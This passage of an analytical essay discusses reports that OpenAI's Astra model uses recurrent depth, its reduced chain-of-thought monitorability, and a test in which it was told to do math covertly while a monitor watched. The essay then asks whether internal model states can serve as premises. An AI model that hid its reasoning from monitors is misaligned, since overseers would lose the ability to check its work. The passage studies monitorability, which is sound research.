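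Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, goes further and states as fact that OpenAI used the method in part of the model. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible. That comes close to confirming the report, but Pachocki left the details of the architecture for later.

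Kahn also writes that the method leaves part of the chain of thought outside natural language. This is a little misleading, because every transformer does computation that doesn't appear in the text it produces. Repeating layers lets it do more of this computation for each token.

OpenAI's documents confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but don't attribute this to recurrence. The *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the decline without mentioning architecture. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning and is much better at controlling its chain of thought. For example, it followed an instruction to alternate lowercase and capital letters throughout its reasoning about a physics problem.

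OpenAI says in the card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the improved control. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, likewise attributed the drop in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to "architecture changes".

But the card's statement is about control, so architecture may still have helped Astra do more without writing. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So does lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction. Pachocki's figure doesn't show how much Astra gained from extra depth, because he compared Astra with GPT-4, not its immediate predecessor.

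Astra still seems to need to reason in words on longer problems. OpenAI chose math problems that took the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to do them secretly during a coding task. It could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and actions detected the math every time.

### Whether a premise has to be a sentence

Models' written reasoning is moving away from ordinary prose. The UK institute found that Astra's chain of thought was compressed but generally understandable, though it had more unclear phrases than before. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a few short sentences about an instruction to alternate capital and small letters, then worked out the physics in a single line, "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". A reader who knows the notation can still see what the model calculated and which answer it drew from the result.

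Internal states are less like sentences, but people can reason from things that aren't sentences, such as maps. A hiker who sees on a map that a river runs between her and the village concludes that she will have to cross it. The map can be right or wrong about the river, and she draws her conclusion from what it shows. Haiku's Texas features meet the same two conditions. They would have been wrong in the prompt about Oakland, and replacing them changed the answer to fit the replacement.

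An account of inference that requires language-like representations might not count lists of numbers as premises. Brandom would also exclude them, because he thinks a premise must be something other people can ask the speaker to defend. Nobody can challenge a list of numbers without first translating it into a claim, and the model might then be defending the translation rather than the numbers.

Continuous thoughts raise a problem that the map doesn't, because a single thought may hold two premises at once. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, the model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It can start from the 180 metres he runs each time or the 9 sprints he runs each week, and either leads to the correct answer of 540 metres. When the researchers translated the model's first continuous thought into tokens, both 180 and 9 were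 among the most likely ones.

On the logic puzzles, the states seemed to keep several lines of search open, including some that led nowhere. A reasoner accepts its premises, and keeping a possibility open isn't accepting it. But gradually discarding dead ends doesn't look much like recognising a chick's sex at a glance either. The distinction between inference and skill fails in such cases because it assumes that each step of reasoning rests on a definite claim.

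If the model later explains that James runs 180 metres each time and therefore 540 in a week, it describes one of the routes to the answer that its internal state may have contained. The explanation would be a sound argument for the answer, and "180" would correspond to something in the model. But the explanation would show a single line of reasoning when there may have been two.
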